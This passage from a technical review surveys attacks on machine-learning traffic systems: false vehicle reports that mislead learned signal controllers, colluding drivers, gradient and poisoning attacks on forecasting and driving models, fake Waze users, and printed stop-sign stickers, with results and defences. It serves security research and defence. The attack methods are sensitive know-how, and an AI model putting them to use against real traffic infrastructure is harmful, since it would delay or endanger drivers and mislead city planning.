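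In the main version of the attack, the attacker records which lights the controller chooses and trains a surrogate model to predict them from the queues on one approach. The attacker then uses gradient steps on the surrogate to find a change to the report that makes the controller choose different lights. The table gives mean waiting times in seconds. The two middle columns cover every vehicle in the simulated network, and the last two cover only those in the eight controlled lanes, so the overall figure is not an average of the last two columns.

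| False reports | All vehicles, up to 10 invented per lane | All vehicles, up to 20 invented per lane | Attacker's approach, up to 10 | Other approaches, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Random additions | 9.8 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| Chosen with the surrogate | 15.4 | 27.2 | 1.7 | 14.8 |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 | 2.1 | 18.3 |

Always reporting the maximum queue does as much damage as using the surrogate, and it requires no knowledge of the controller. The attacker can only add vehicles, so the gradient steps mostly push both queues to the limit anyway. Better information hardly helps the attacker. A surrogate trained on all four approaches predicted the controller's choice 99 per cent of the time instead of 79, but the resulting waits were similar, at 16.7 and 26.7 seconds. In a separate comparison with up to ten invented vehicles per lane, an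 attacker using the controller's own gradients caused a wait of 17.0 seconds, against 16.4 with the surrogate. Even adding vehicles at random nearly doubled the average wait, though Saleh and colleagues describe this as a failed attack.

Drivers on the other approaches bear almost all of the delay. Inventing up to ten vehicles per lane raised the share of green time given to the attacker's approach from 46 to 66 per cent, and inventing up to 20 raised it to 72 per cent. The attacker gains very little, because vehicles on that approach waited only 2.2 seconds without the attack. Saving half a second gives a driver little reason to attack, but the attack would suit someone who wanted to cause delay.

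Under all but one of the attacks, the learned controller kept the average wait no longer than fixed timing did. Fixed timing gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds at the same junction, and false reports cannot change that because a fixed plan ignores them. The exception was an attack that raised the wait to 56.4 seconds, but that attacker had access to the controller's internals and could raise or lower any of the 16 numbers, which no one at the roadside could do. On these figures, a city that responded to any of the other attacks by switching to fixed timing would not shorten the average wait and would probably lengthen it. The size of the difference depends on how well the fixed plan suits the junction, and it may overstate the learned controller's advantage because the controller was trained in the same kind of simulated traffic.

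Saleh and colleagues trained five more controllers in the same way from different random starting points. With up to ten invented vehicles per lane, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and the worst of the five reached 13.3. The controller in the table was therefore unusually vulnerable, with an average wait of 15.4 seconds. The attack also worked when they raised or lowered traffic demand by 20 per cent, and it had the largest relative effect when traffic was light. They tested only one junction and left defences for later work.

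### Colluding drivers and a controller that does not learn

Drivers could gain more by cheating at every junction they pass. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, simulated 493 vehicles on a road network based on Monaco's, with reinforcement learning controlling the signals at 30 junctions. Thirty of the vehicles could each pretend to be up to ten vehicles. These colluders shared information and used reinforcement learning to decide how many vehicles to claim at each junction.

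The colluding drivers' average wait fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2, while other drivers' average wait rose about 62 per cent, from 25.3 seconds to 40.9. In total, the other drivers lost roughly 17 seconds for every second the colluders saved. That ratio is uncertain because the harm to others varied widely depending on which vehicles colluded. Each colluder gained less as more vehicles joined, because colluders on crossing roads compete for the same green light.

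A much simpler strategy, in which every colluder always claimed to be ten vehicles, cut their average wait to just under 2 seconds and achieved 94 per cent of the learned strategy's saving. This weakens one defence that Qu and colleagues suggest, updating the signal policy often. They reason that colluders need many rounds of practice, perhaps a year's worth in real life, to learn a policy's weaknesses, but colluders who always claim the maximum need no practice.

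Similar attacks work on a controller that involves no learning. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) studied I-SIG, a system with human-written rules developed in an American research project. I-SIG takes the reported position and speed of every connected vehicle, estimates when each will reach the junction, and calculates the signal timings that minimise total delay or queue length.

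The attacker in this study does use machine learning, though. Vehicles and signals broadcast their data openly, so an attacker can record both and train a surrogate model to predict the signal timings. Huang and colleagues used decision trees, which predict through a series of yes-or-no questions about the traffic, and trained them on data from a 30-hour simulation. When the surrogate ran the signals in place of I-SIG, total delay rose by only 1.5 per cent, so it was a good copy. They then used it to choose false reports to send to the real I-SIG. One invented vehicle per attack, reported as arriving late, increased total delay by 19 per cent, and up to ten invented vehicles increased it by 23 per cent.

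The attacker could not turn conflicting lights green at the same time or exceed the limits on green time, because separate safety equipment in the signal cabinet prevents both. The attack therefore caused delays rather than collisions between vehicles that both had a green light.

These results suggest that the main weakness is that the controllers act on reports without checking them. A hand-written rule that gave the green light to the longest reported queue would respond to false queues in the same way. But the studies do not rule out that learning makes the damage worse. Average waiting time nearly tripled in the Cologne simulation with up to ten invented vehicles per lane, while total delay rose by at most 23 per cent for I-SIG. However, the two studies used different junctions, traffic levels and false reports. The differences among the separately trained Cologne controllers show that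 training has some influence. Isolating that influence would require testing a learned and a hand-written controller with the same false reports at the same junction.

Other attacks target the learning itself. Saleh and colleagues list earlier attacks that distort the rewards of signal controllers, and others that act only at critical moments. They rebuilt a rule of the second kind, which intervenes when the controller is close to choosing a different action. At the Cologne junction, only about 4 per cent of decisions met this condition and the average wait was unchanged, although they caution that the rule would need adjusting for each junction.

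### Screening out implausible reports

A city could counter these attacks by rejecting reports that make no sense. Saleh and colleagues suggest comparing a junction's approaches with one another and limiting how fast a reported queue can grow. Huang and colleagues suggest looking for vehicles that behave oddly, such as one that crawls towards a junction for no reason, and Qu and colleagues propose stricter certificates and live anomaly detection. None of the three papers tests these checks.

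Certificates alone would not stop the attack on I-SIG, because they prove that a message comes from an authorised device, and the attacker uses such a device to send false data. They would help more against colluders who each pretend to be ten vehicles, if no vehicle can hold several certificates.

A limit on queue growth would catch only careless attackers. Suppose no more than five cars can join a lane in ten seconds. A filter with this limit would reject a queue that jumped from two cars to 12 between decisions. An adaptive attacker would add five cars at each of two consecutive decisions and reach 12 after 20 seconds.

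A check on whether the queue shrinks during a green light would be harder to get past. Real cars drive away, perhaps one every two seconds, so a queue that stays at 12 through several greens is suspicious. The attacker would have to make invented cars appear to leave and then build the queue up again. The false queue would then be short for part of the time, so the check would probably reduce the damage but not end it.

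Range checks are even weaker against the attack on I-SIG. The attacker picks false arrival times from those recorded in earlier traffic, so each one is plausible on its own. But if a late vehicle appeared every time the system recalculated, a detector that compared reports over several hours might find the pattern.

Any filter can also reject accurate reports. Queues grow quickly when a football match ends, for example, and a controller that ignored them would keep those drivers waiting. More robust training does not avoid this problem, because the controller can receive identical numbers for a false queue of 12 and a real one. A camera or a detector in the road could tell them apart by counting cars. However, according to Huang and colleagues, connected-vehicle reports are appealing partly because they cost less than fixed sensors.

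### Attacks on learned driving policies

Constant exaggeration worked well against traffic signals, but timing matters more in attacks on driving policies. Suppose a policy steers towards the centre of the lane, and an attacker shifts every reported position 20 centimetres to the left. The car moves right until its reported position is central, which leaves it 20 centimetres to the right of the true centre. This hardly matters on a wide, empty road, but the car will hit a parked lorry on its right if it would otherwise have passed with 15 centimetres to spare.

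*Sharpening the Spear* (2025) argues that many earlier attacks interfere almost constantly, although the moments when interference could cause a crash are rare and depend on the situation. An attacker that learns by trial and error could save effort by acting less often, but then it explores too little and its training becomes unstable. The paper proposes collecting examples of successful attacks, training an "expert" to imitate them, and using it to guide the attacker's training. It reports a higher collision rate and greater efficiency than earlier methods.

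Once an attacker has decided what the car should do, finding the false observation is an evasion problem of the kind described earlier. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), which trains a driving policy to withstand attacks at rare moments, writes it as

minimise ‖*u* − *π*(*s* + *δ*)‖² over *δ*, with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*

where *s* is the true observation, *π* is the driving policy and *u* is the action the attacker wants, such as a particular steering angle. The method solves this with repeated gradient sign steps, which require the policy's gradients, but *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that altered observations can also transfer between policies with different designs. The survey describes attacks in two stages. The attacker first trains a harmful policy by rewarding disruption, and then computes observations that make the target copy that policy's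 actions.

If a car has several kinds of sensor, an attacker may be able to reach only one of them. *STA* (2026), which evaluates policies for such cars, criticises earlier attacks for assuming access to every sensor and for altering the observation at each moment independently. Some newer attacks link their changes over time, but most of these target policies that use a single kind of sensor.

Demontis and colleagues surveyed 86 studies of reinforcement-learning security, including attacks on learned driving. Most of the driving attacks they list target end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Many try to push the car out of its lane by painting patterns on the road, adding an object or changing the sensor data. Three of the attacks corrupt training. One is the backdoor in *Stop-and-Go*, another alters rewards so that the car takes a different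 route, and the third plants a backdoor that a nearby vehicle activates by the way it drives, causing a collision. Two others target cooperating vehicles, either to cause collisions or to slow traffic.

The main defence is to train the driving policy against an attacker. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this with an adversary that looks for the policy's critical weaknesses. Such training can become unstable and can worsen performance when nobody is attacking, and the paper tries to prevent both problems. It favours digital attacks because they are easier to carry out than physical ones and explore a policy's weaknesses more systematically. These are good reasons to use digital attacks in development, but they also make the attacks' success rates a poor guide to how often an attacker on a real road would succeed.

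### What the simulations leave out

Demontis and colleagues found that researchers have not tried most of these attacks on actual cars, probably because of the cost, and that only a few studies consider whether the attacker's actions are physically feasible. Most studies also leave out sensor noise, calibration errors, weather and processing delays. Delay is a particular problem for an attacker who has to compute a new false observation for each moment, because the car may have moved before the calculation ends. Some attackers avoid this by preparing a single change in advance that works in many situations. Few of the attacks are black-box attacks, which work without knowledge of the system's internals, although most outsiders would lack that knowledge of a carmaker's software.

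The traffic-signal simulations leave out how people might respond to an attack. Engineers might notice that waits had tripled, and drivers who never got a green light might complain, take another route or drive through on red. A limit on green time, like the 30 seconds in the I-SIG simulation, would also stop a controller from favouring one approach indefinitely. On the other hand, many real cars send no reports, and real reports arrive late or not at all, so each false report could have more influence.

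The Cologne study also leaves out neighbouring junctions. A long enough queue can block the junction behind it, which would spread the delay well beyond the drivers in the table. Well-coordinated signals nearby might instead hold traffic back and limit the delay. Saleh and colleagues raise both possibilities but leave them to future work.

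## Corrupted data in traffic forecasting, mapping and city planning

Besides using connected-vehicle reports to time signals, cities and companies combine them with readings from road sensors and phones to map current traffic, forecast traffic for the next hour and plan new roads. In some of these uses, false data can do harm for much longer than in signal timing.

### From road sensors and phones to decisions

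Wire loops under the road detect passing vehicles, cameras count them at junctions, and phones and connected vehicles send their positions and speeds. *Security and Privacy Issues in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Hahn, Munir and Behzadan, 2021) describes a hierarchy in which regional servers can analyse such data for local decisions and a central authority makes decisions for the whole system. The first step is usually traffic state estimation, which works out the current speed, volume or queue on each road, including roads without a sensor. A forecasting model then uses recent estimates to predict the next few values, and a routing program, dispatcher or planner acts on the result.

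Route guidance works in minutes. An app that sends a driver round a jam can change its advice at the next junction.

Transit agencies and taxi fleets plan hours or days ahead. Suppose an operator divides ten buses between two routes in proportion to forecast passengers. With forecasts of 1,200 and 800, the routes get six buses and four. If false records add 200 passengers to the second route's forecast, its share rises to about 4.55 buses, which rounds to five, so each route gets five. The operator can correct this once ticket sales show that the extra passengers don't exist.

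Road and land-use plans take years to prepare, and a city that has built a road in the wrong place will probably keep it.

Surveys of the subject give little space to how long the affected decisions last. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Wang, Wang and Ban) sorts attackers' goals by whether they affect individual users, a local corridor or a whole network. *Cyber resilience of connected and autonomous transportation systems (Phase I)* (Noruzoliaee and Nazari, 2025) uses a similar scale, from single vehicles through corridors and fleets to regional networks. Both scales measure how much of the road system an attack reaches, so a decision that lasts five minutes can rank the same as one that lasts thirty years.

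### How a forecasting model spreads a false reading

Most recent forecasting models treat the road network as a graph. Each sensor is a point, and lines connect sensors that are close together by road. The model predicts the traffic at each sensor partly from readings at its neighbours, because a queue at one junction is good evidence that the road behind it will soon slow down.

Three sensors in a row, A, B and C, all read 60 mph (97 km/h). In each layer of a very simple model, a sensor's new value is half its own value plus half the average of its neighbours' values. An attacker changes A's reading to 20 mph. After one layer, B's value is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50, and C's is still 60. After the second layer, C's value is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55, even though C has no direct link to A and the attacker changed only A's reading.

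Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, derived an upper limit on this effect. If the attacker alters *η* sensors by at most *ε*, the squared change in the model's internal values after *L* layers is at most

(*λβC*)²ᴸ · *ε*² · *η*

where *λ* is the largest weight in the model, *β* depends on its activation function, and *C* is the largest number of neighbours that any sensor has. With *λβ* = 1 and two layers, raising *C* from 3 to 4 raises the first factor from 81 to 256. This is a ceiling on the damage, though, and a model with a high ceiling need not be easy to attack.

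Experiments disagree on whether well-connected sensors make better targets. When Liu and colleagues used a standard gradient attack on San Francisco Bay Area data, choosing the sensors with the most neighbours did no more damage than choosing at random. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) found that attacking the best-connected sensors caused the largest error in three of four settings. An attacker could identify these sensors from a public road map without access to the model.

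### Experiments on forecasts

Three studies used recorded Californian traffic data to test attacks on forecasting models. The PEMS-BAY dataset contains speeds from 325 sensors in the Bay Area, and METR-LA contains speeds from 207 sensors in Los Angeles County. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models* (Poudel and Li, 2021) used hourly vehicle counts from 150 sensors in Los Angeles.

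| Study and data | Sensors altered | Error measured over | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poudel and Li, model DCRNN | All 150 | All sensors | 770 vehicles | 1,186 vehicles |
| Poudel and Li, model GCGRNN | All 150 | All sensors | 530 vehicles | 670 vehicles |
| Liu and colleagues, PEMS-BAY | 10% | All sensors | 1.98 mph | 6.13 mph |
| Liu and colleagues, METR-LA | 10% | All sensors | 6.35 mph | 7.94 mph |
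| Zhang, PEMS-BAY | 5 (1.5%) | Those 5 | 1.9 mph | 6.1 mph |
| Zhang, METR-LA | 5 (2.4%) | Those 5 | 4.0 mph | 8.8 mph |

The first two rows give root mean squared errors, and the rest give mean absolute errors. The last four rows are for the Graph WaveNet model.

Liu and colleagues describe their Bay Area result as a degradation of 67.8 per cent, which understates it because they divided the increase in error by the error after the attack. Relative to the original error, the increase is about 210 per cent.

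The attack could shift each altered reading by up to half the full range of speeds, which is 35 mph if the range is 0 to 70. A traffic engineer would surely notice if the recorded speed on a free-flowing motorway suddenly halved, although Liu and colleagues call the changes imperceptible to humans. The attacker also had to control about 32 sensors across the Bay Area. Visiting that many roadside cabinets seems unrealistic, but someone who broke into the server that collects the readings might control all of them.

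An attacker targeting a forecast, unlike one targeting a sign reader, cannot know the right answer at the time of the attack. Liu and colleagues' attacker therefore used the model's own forecast, with a little random noise added, in place of the true value. A method for picking the most influential sensors at each moment added little to the error, which still reached 5.90 mph when sensors were chosen at random. An attacker without access to the model, who worked from a surrogate model of a different design, raised the error from 1.98 to 4.56.

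Poudel and Li also tested two much older methods. Linear regression lost less than 3 per cent of its accuracy. A historical average, which forecasts traffic for this Monday at 8 a.m. from previous Mondays at that hour, lost none because it does not use current readings.

Robustness of this kind is little use if the forecast is already poor. Linear regression had an error of 1,870 vehicles before the attack, far higher than that of either neural network during one. The historical average is more useful. Its error stayed at 935 vehicles, lower than DCRNN's under attack (1,186) but higher than GCGRNN's (670). A traffic centre could keep it as a check and investigate when it differs widely from the neural network's forecast, though the two would also differ after a real crash.

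False readings from today don't affect the average, but those from earlier days can. If the average uses four Mondays and an attacker falsifies the count for one of them by 400 vehicles, every forecast made from those four is wrong by 100.

### Attacks on a single corridor

The average error over a whole network is a poor measure of an attack on one road. In the PEMS-BAY test in the table, Zhang raised the error at five sensors by 4.2 mph. If no other sensor changed, the average error over all 325 rose by less than 0.1 mph. A city that monitored only overall accuracy would see nothing unusual, while drivers on the affected corridor received a bad forecast.

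Zhang also designed an attack that imitates the start of a real jam. It alters the readings from the five sensors and their immediate neighbours. The size of the change has no fixed limit, but the attack penalises readings that disagree with neighbouring sensors or jump suddenly. In one Bay Area example, it lowered the reported speeds from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, a believable slowdown. The model then forecast 31 mph, apparently because the readings resembled the start of congestion.

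The table converts the forecasts in this example into travel times over five miles (8 km).

| | Speed | Time over five miles |
|---|---|---|
| True traffic | 68.1 mph | 4.4 minutes |
| Forecast without a defence | 31 mph | 9.7 minutes |
| Forecast after adversarial training on this attack | 53.9 mph | 5.6 minutes |
| Forecast with Zhang's detector added | 60.3 mph | 5.0 minutes |

Zhang reports that the attack adds 26 per cent to the travel time and that this is enough to make a routing service divert drivers. That figure matches the result for the model with adversarial training. Without a defence, the forecast time more than doubles. Whether the service would divert drivers depends on how long the next-best route takes. If that route takes six minutes, the service would divert them only if it used the undefended model's forecast.

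Liu and colleagues used adversarial training to cut the error under several simple attacks from about 6.2 to about 2.5 mph, with hardly any loss of accuracy on clean data. But against Zhang's imitation jam, a model trained on attacks with a fixed size limit did almost as badly as an undefended one. On PEMS-BAY, its corridor error was 39.7 mph, compared with 41.1 mph for the undefended model. Training on imitation jams reduced the error to 14.3 mph.

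Zhang's detector, VetTraffic, compares each reading with those upstream and downstream and passes a suspicion score to the forecasting model, which can then give the reading less weight. This lowered the error further, to 11.9 mph. The detector outperformed adversarial training in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. An adaptive attacker who also tried to keep the suspicion score low raised the error only to 13.6 mph.

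The gains are modest, given that the model's usual error on such a corridor is about 2 mph. In Los Angeles, the detector lowered the same model's error from 29.3 to 26.6 mph, which is still too large for the forecast to be useful to a driver.

The detector flagged between 62 and 100 per cent of attacked readings and raised no false alarms in the slowest quarter of the clean data, so the imitation jams differed detectably from real slow traffic. But that quarter probably consists mostly of ordinary rush hours, and a crash that stops traffic within a minute may look much more like an attack. Zhang acknowledges that the detector could wrongly flag a real event.

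### Poisoning a model towards a chosen result

All of these experiments changed the input to a trained model, so this report classes them as evasion attacks. Wang, Wang and Ban's survey also calls them data poisoning, a term it uses for any manipulation of transport data. An attack can be both if the altered input is later used for training, as it would be in the bus-departure forecasts described earlier. Liu and colleagues note that companies often update forecasting models as new data arrive, perhaps every hour.

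Traffic state estimation is exposed in the same way. Wang and colleagues note in the survey that a wrong travel time can send drivers into the congestion they wanted to avoid. Many estimators also have physical limits built in, such as a maximum queue or speed, which make an attack harder to calculate. Suppose a program averages 100 speed reports but never returns more than 50 km/h, and the average is exactly 50 km/h. Lowering one report by 10 km/h lowers the estimate by 0.1 km/h, but raising it by 10 km/h has no effect. Because the slope differs in each direction, the estimate has no single gradient at that point.

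Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, built an attack from these one-sided slopes. The attacker starts with the trained model they want, *y*\*, and looks for small changes to the training data that produce it:

minimise |*S*(*x*) − *y*\*|² over *x*, with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ *δ*

Here *x*₀ is the unaltered training data, *x* the altered data, and *S*(*x*) the model trained on *x*. In each round, the attacker finds the data point with the most influence, moves it in the direction that brings the model closest to the target, and retrains the model.

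Wang and colleagues prove that this reaches the target. Write *G* for the squared distance that the attacker is minimising. After *k* rounds,

*G*(after *k* rounds) ≤ (1 − *σ*/*L*)ᵏ · *G*(at the start)

where *σ* and *L* are the smallest and largest curvature of *G*. If *σ*/*L* is 0.1, at most 35 per cent of the squared distance remains after 10 rounds and about 0.5 per cent after 50.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows the model and all the training data, and that some permitted set of altered data produces the target. Training must have a single solution that changes by a limited amount when the data change. *G* must also be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least *σ* in every direction.

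Wang and colleagues say that using a squared distance satisfies this last condition, but that seems wrong in general. Suppose the model is the average of two speed reports and the target is 40 km/h. Reports of 40 and 40 produce the target, and so do 30 and 50, so *G* is zero along a whole line of possible data and has a flat bottom. The attack could still succeed, since either report can be changed until the average is 40, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover this case, and many models have this property.

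The small experiment used recorded vehicle movements from the US-101 motorway and a linear support vector machine, a classifier that draws a straight boundary between two groups. The classifier predicted lane changes from a car's sideways speed and the gap ahead. Its weights for the two measurements were −7.64 and −13.34, and the attacker wanted to make them equal. The attack did this by slightly changing four data points, whereas an ordinary gradient attack stopped before reaching that goal. Even here, some of the theorem's conditions probably fail, because moving a point that is already far from the boundary usually doesn't change the classifier.

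The experiment is therefore better evidence for the method than for the guarantee. It also doesn't show how much harm the new weights would do, since equal weights are a convenient target but not an obviously dangerous one. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because training one can lead to many different solutions, and Wang and colleagues leave them to future work.

### False vehicles on a live map

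Navigation apps estimate traffic from their users' phones, so an attacker can try to add fake users. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one person operates many false identities. In *Exploiting Social Navigation*, Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues reported that fake drivers could create fake jams on Waze, a popular navigation app, and change the routes it recommended.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, measured the effect of virtual vehicles on the live Waze service. They chose remote roads, worked mostly between 3 and 5 a.m., and stopped if a real Waze user came near, which happened twice. One slow virtual vehicle always made an empty road appear congested. With no other traffic, the false jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes.

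On a busy road, the attacker has to outweigh real drivers. Wang and colleagues sent groups of fast and slow virtual cars along a road together and worked out how Waze combined their speeds. It gave extra weight to the larger group:

displayed speed = (speed of larger group × its size + overall average × size of smaller group) / total number of cars

If two real cars pass at 65 mph and three false ones at 25 mph, the plain average is 41 mph, just above the 40 mph at which Waze marked such a road as congested. The weighted formula gives (25 × 3 + 41 × 2) / 5 = 31.4 mph, so the road appears congested. With three real cars and two false ones, the formula would give 58.6 mph, against a plain average of 49 mph. The weighting moves the estimate toward the speed of the larger group, so it limits the effect of false cars only until they outnumber real ones, after which it helps the attacker.

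In a longer test, three slow virtual cars kept a false jam on the map for 50 minutes, even though two fast ones passed every ten minutes. Real drivers might be even less likely to correct a false jam, because the app may divert those whose phones would show that the road was clear. Waze diverted users only when it estimated that the detour was quicker, so how many it diverts depends on the roads nearby.

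False accidents and roadworks entered on Waze also appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later, but false congestion did not. These tests ran on the companies' own servers, but they are about ten years old, so the companies may have changed their systems since. Researchers still regard the problem as open. *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) examines its effects on navigation apps, and Eryonucu's *ARGUS* addresses how to stop false devices when they register.

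In Wang and colleagues' own defence, the service records when two phones are near each other. Over time, these records link most real phones into one large network. Software pretending to be a phone cannot be physically near another phone, so a thousand false phones would connect to that network only through the few real phones their owner has. The defence worked in large simulations, but it would not stop someone with enough real phones, such as the artist who faked a jam on Google Maps with 99 of them. It would also require a company to keep records of who had been near whom.

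### An illustrative planning decision

There is almost no direct evidence about attacks on long-term planning. Poudel and Li's forecasts extend 12 hours ahead, and those of Liu and colleagues one hour. The Waze jams lasted less than an hour. None of these experiments tests whether false data changes a decision about where to build. In their survey, Wang and colleagues know of only one study that assesses the risk from data poisoning in transport, and they found no research dedicated to attacks on data about pedestrians and cyclists, which a city would need to plan crossings and cycle lanes. The danger to planning is therefore an inference from short-term forecasting, false users on maps, and the clustering experiments described earlier.

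In a hypothetical attack of this kind, 15 false phones could change where a city builds a bus lane. Suppose the city has money for one lane and will build it on corridor A or B, whichever has more daily trips. It buys phone data in which each sampled phone stands for 20 people. The data contain 510 daily trips on A and 500 on B, so the city estimates 10,200 trips on A and 10,000 on B. Someone who wants the lane on B adds 15 false phones that each make one trip a day there. This raises the estimate for B by 15 × 20 = 300 trips to 10,300, which puts it ahead of A.

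The attack needs few false phones because the data company scales up its sample, so each phone represents several people. It could need even fewer if the company gives more weight to people from districts with few sampled phones. Four false phones that each stood for 60 people would add 240 trips, which is also enough.

However, the original ranking was already unreliable. If each sampled trip were an independent draw from everyone's travel, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the corridors by about 640 trips, and the original difference was only 200. A careful analyst would have treated the corridors as tied and chosen between them on other grounds, such as cost or safety. If A had 15,000 trips and B 10,000, the attacker would need more than 250 false phones instead of 15. False data can most easily change close decisions, where a city also loses least by choosing wrongly,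 provided that the original figures were sound.

### Independent counts, robust statistics and human review

The city could put vehicle counters, which false phones cannot trigger, on both corridors. If the phone data implied 3 per cent more traffic on B than the counter recorded, the city would have little reason to suspect an attack, because two ways of measuring traffic often disagree by that much. But if it scaled its phone estimates to match the counts, it would remove the extra 300 trips without noticing the attack. The false phones could still distort where trips seemed to start and finish, which counters can't check, and this might lead the city to move a bus stop.

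Counters cost money, so the city has to choose where to put them. Yu, Thorpe and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing*, group possible attacks by the best routing response to each, then place sensors on the roads that distinguish one group from another. They illustrate the method on a standard model of Anaheim, California, with more than 900 road links. By the same principle, the city would put counters on A and B before streets that could not affect the choice between them.

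Robust statistics such as the median help only against some patterns of false data. If the 15 phones appear on 10 days of a 30-day month, they raise the average daily total on B by 100 trips but will probably change the median much less. If they appear every day, the median rises by the full 300 trips. A cap on how many people one phone can represent would stop the attack with four phones, but not the one with 15.

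Slow decisions leave time for people to question the data. Bus drivers and residents know roughly how busy a road is, and officials can order a second survey before they spend any money. But people can't tell 10,000 trips from 10,300 by watching a road. Reviewers would do better to check whether a decision depends on a small difference in a single dataset, which they can do without knowing whether anyone has tampered with it.

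They should also ask before construction starts. A new bus lane makes buses faster and attracts passengers, so ridership on B would probably rise after the lane opened. The city could easily take that increase as proof that its original figures were right.

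## Physical tests on research driving systems

Most of the attacks on sign readers and object detectors described so far changed a digital image directly. On a street, an attacker has to change a physical object, and printing, weather and the moving car's camera can distort the change before it reaches the model. Researchers have tested such attacks with printed signs, miniature roads, small robots and a few full-size vehicles, often using open-source driving software that they can inspect.

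### What a printed attack has to survive

A camera captures less detail of a sign that is further away. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide is 150 pixels across at 5 metres and 15 at 50 metres. A 5-centimetre square in a sticker's pattern shrinks from ten pixels to one, so a fine pattern that works close up may have no effect from further away. A slanted view squashes the pattern, sunlight and shadow change its colours, and motion blurs it. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour that a computer can calculate. *The Outline of Deception* notes that, for reasons like these, physical attacks usually need much larger changes than digital ones.

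Attackers allow for this by optimising over many conditions at once, a method called expectation over transformation. In the notation used earlier, the attacker solves

maximise the average of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x* + *δ*)), *y*) over many *t*, by choosing *δ*

where each *t* is a simulated combination of distance, angle and lighting, and *δ* may change only the area of the sticker. Some attackers add a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce. Suppose one design fools the model every time at 5 metres but never at 15 or 25, while another fools it 60 per cent of the time at all three distances. A search at 5 metres alone picks the first design. A search over all three picks the second, because its average is 60 per cent against 33. The result depends on which conditions the attacker includes and how much weight each one gets.

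### Stop signs seen over many frames

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues fooled traffic-sign classifiers with printed black and white stickers, designed with a method called RP₂. Lu and colleagues had objected in 2017 that a moving camera records a sign in many frames, from changing distances and angles, so errors in some frames might not matter. For years, studies of such attacks mostly counted the frames a model got wrong, which could not show whether those errors mattered.

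Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on stop-sign detectors would make a car drive past the sign. They printed full-size stop signs for five combinations of attack and detector, and filmed them from the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They then ran a simulated car and deleted its stop-sign detections to match how often the detectors had missed the printed signs. The car used a standard tracking program, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They ran each test ten times.

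None of the five attacks made the car cross the stop line at the speeds between 25 and 35 mph (40 and 56 km/h) where it stopped reliably for a clean sign. Yet RP₂, the most effective attack, had an average success rate of 71.2 per cent against the detector, an older model called YOLO v2. The table shows how often YOLO v2 missed the sign.

| Distance | Clean sign | Original RP₂ stickers | Redesigned stickers |
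|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% | 36.1% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | 65.8% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | 88.0% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | 100% |
| 20–45 m | 100% | 99.9–100% | 100% |

The detector could not detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres, but those distances counted as successes for the attack. The same averaging gives the clean sign a "success rate" of 66.4 per cent, so the stickers added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, the stickers made the sign slightly easier to detect.

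Tracking also protected the car. A tracker starts to follow an object once the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after a run of misses. At 10 to 15 metres, the detector found the sign with the original stickers in 76.2 per cent of frames. If a tracker needs four detections in a row, any four consecutive frames had about a one-in-three chance of starting a track. With the redesigned stickers, the chance was about one in 5,000. Both chances are calculated as if each frame were independent, as in the simulation. On a real road, misses probably come in clusters because consecutive frames look alike, and a long cluster could make the tracker lose the sign.

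*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) attributes the failure of the original attacks largely to their neglect of the vehicle's physical properties, such as how hard it can brake. Wang and colleagues' redesign corrected this by concentrating on distances at which the car still had room to stop, since missing the sign later matters little. It also weighted distances by how long a car spends at them. A car approaching from 40 metres to 5 at constant speed spends four-sevenths of the time beyond 20 metres and one-seventh within 10. Earlier attacks had sampled every apparent size of the sign equally often, which reverses those shares because most of the growth in apparent size happens at close range.

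With the redesign, the car crossed the line in about 70 per cent of runs on average, up from zero. With YOLO v2 at 25 mph, it crossed in all ten runs. With the newer YOLO v5, it crossed in one of ten runs at 25 mph, eight at 30 and all ten at 35. Lu and colleagues' objection therefore held for the older attacks, but an attacker who plans for the car's whole approach to the sign can overcome it, at least in simulation. A car with the stop sign on its map could still use the map to stop.

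The original attacks' zero success rate also depended on the car's settings. At 35 mph, a car needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and 36 metres if it brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared. With the gentler braking, one original attack made the car cross the line in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with those of Autoware, another open-source system. The car might have crossed the line in some of those runs even without an attack, because at 35 to 40 metres the detector found an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames.

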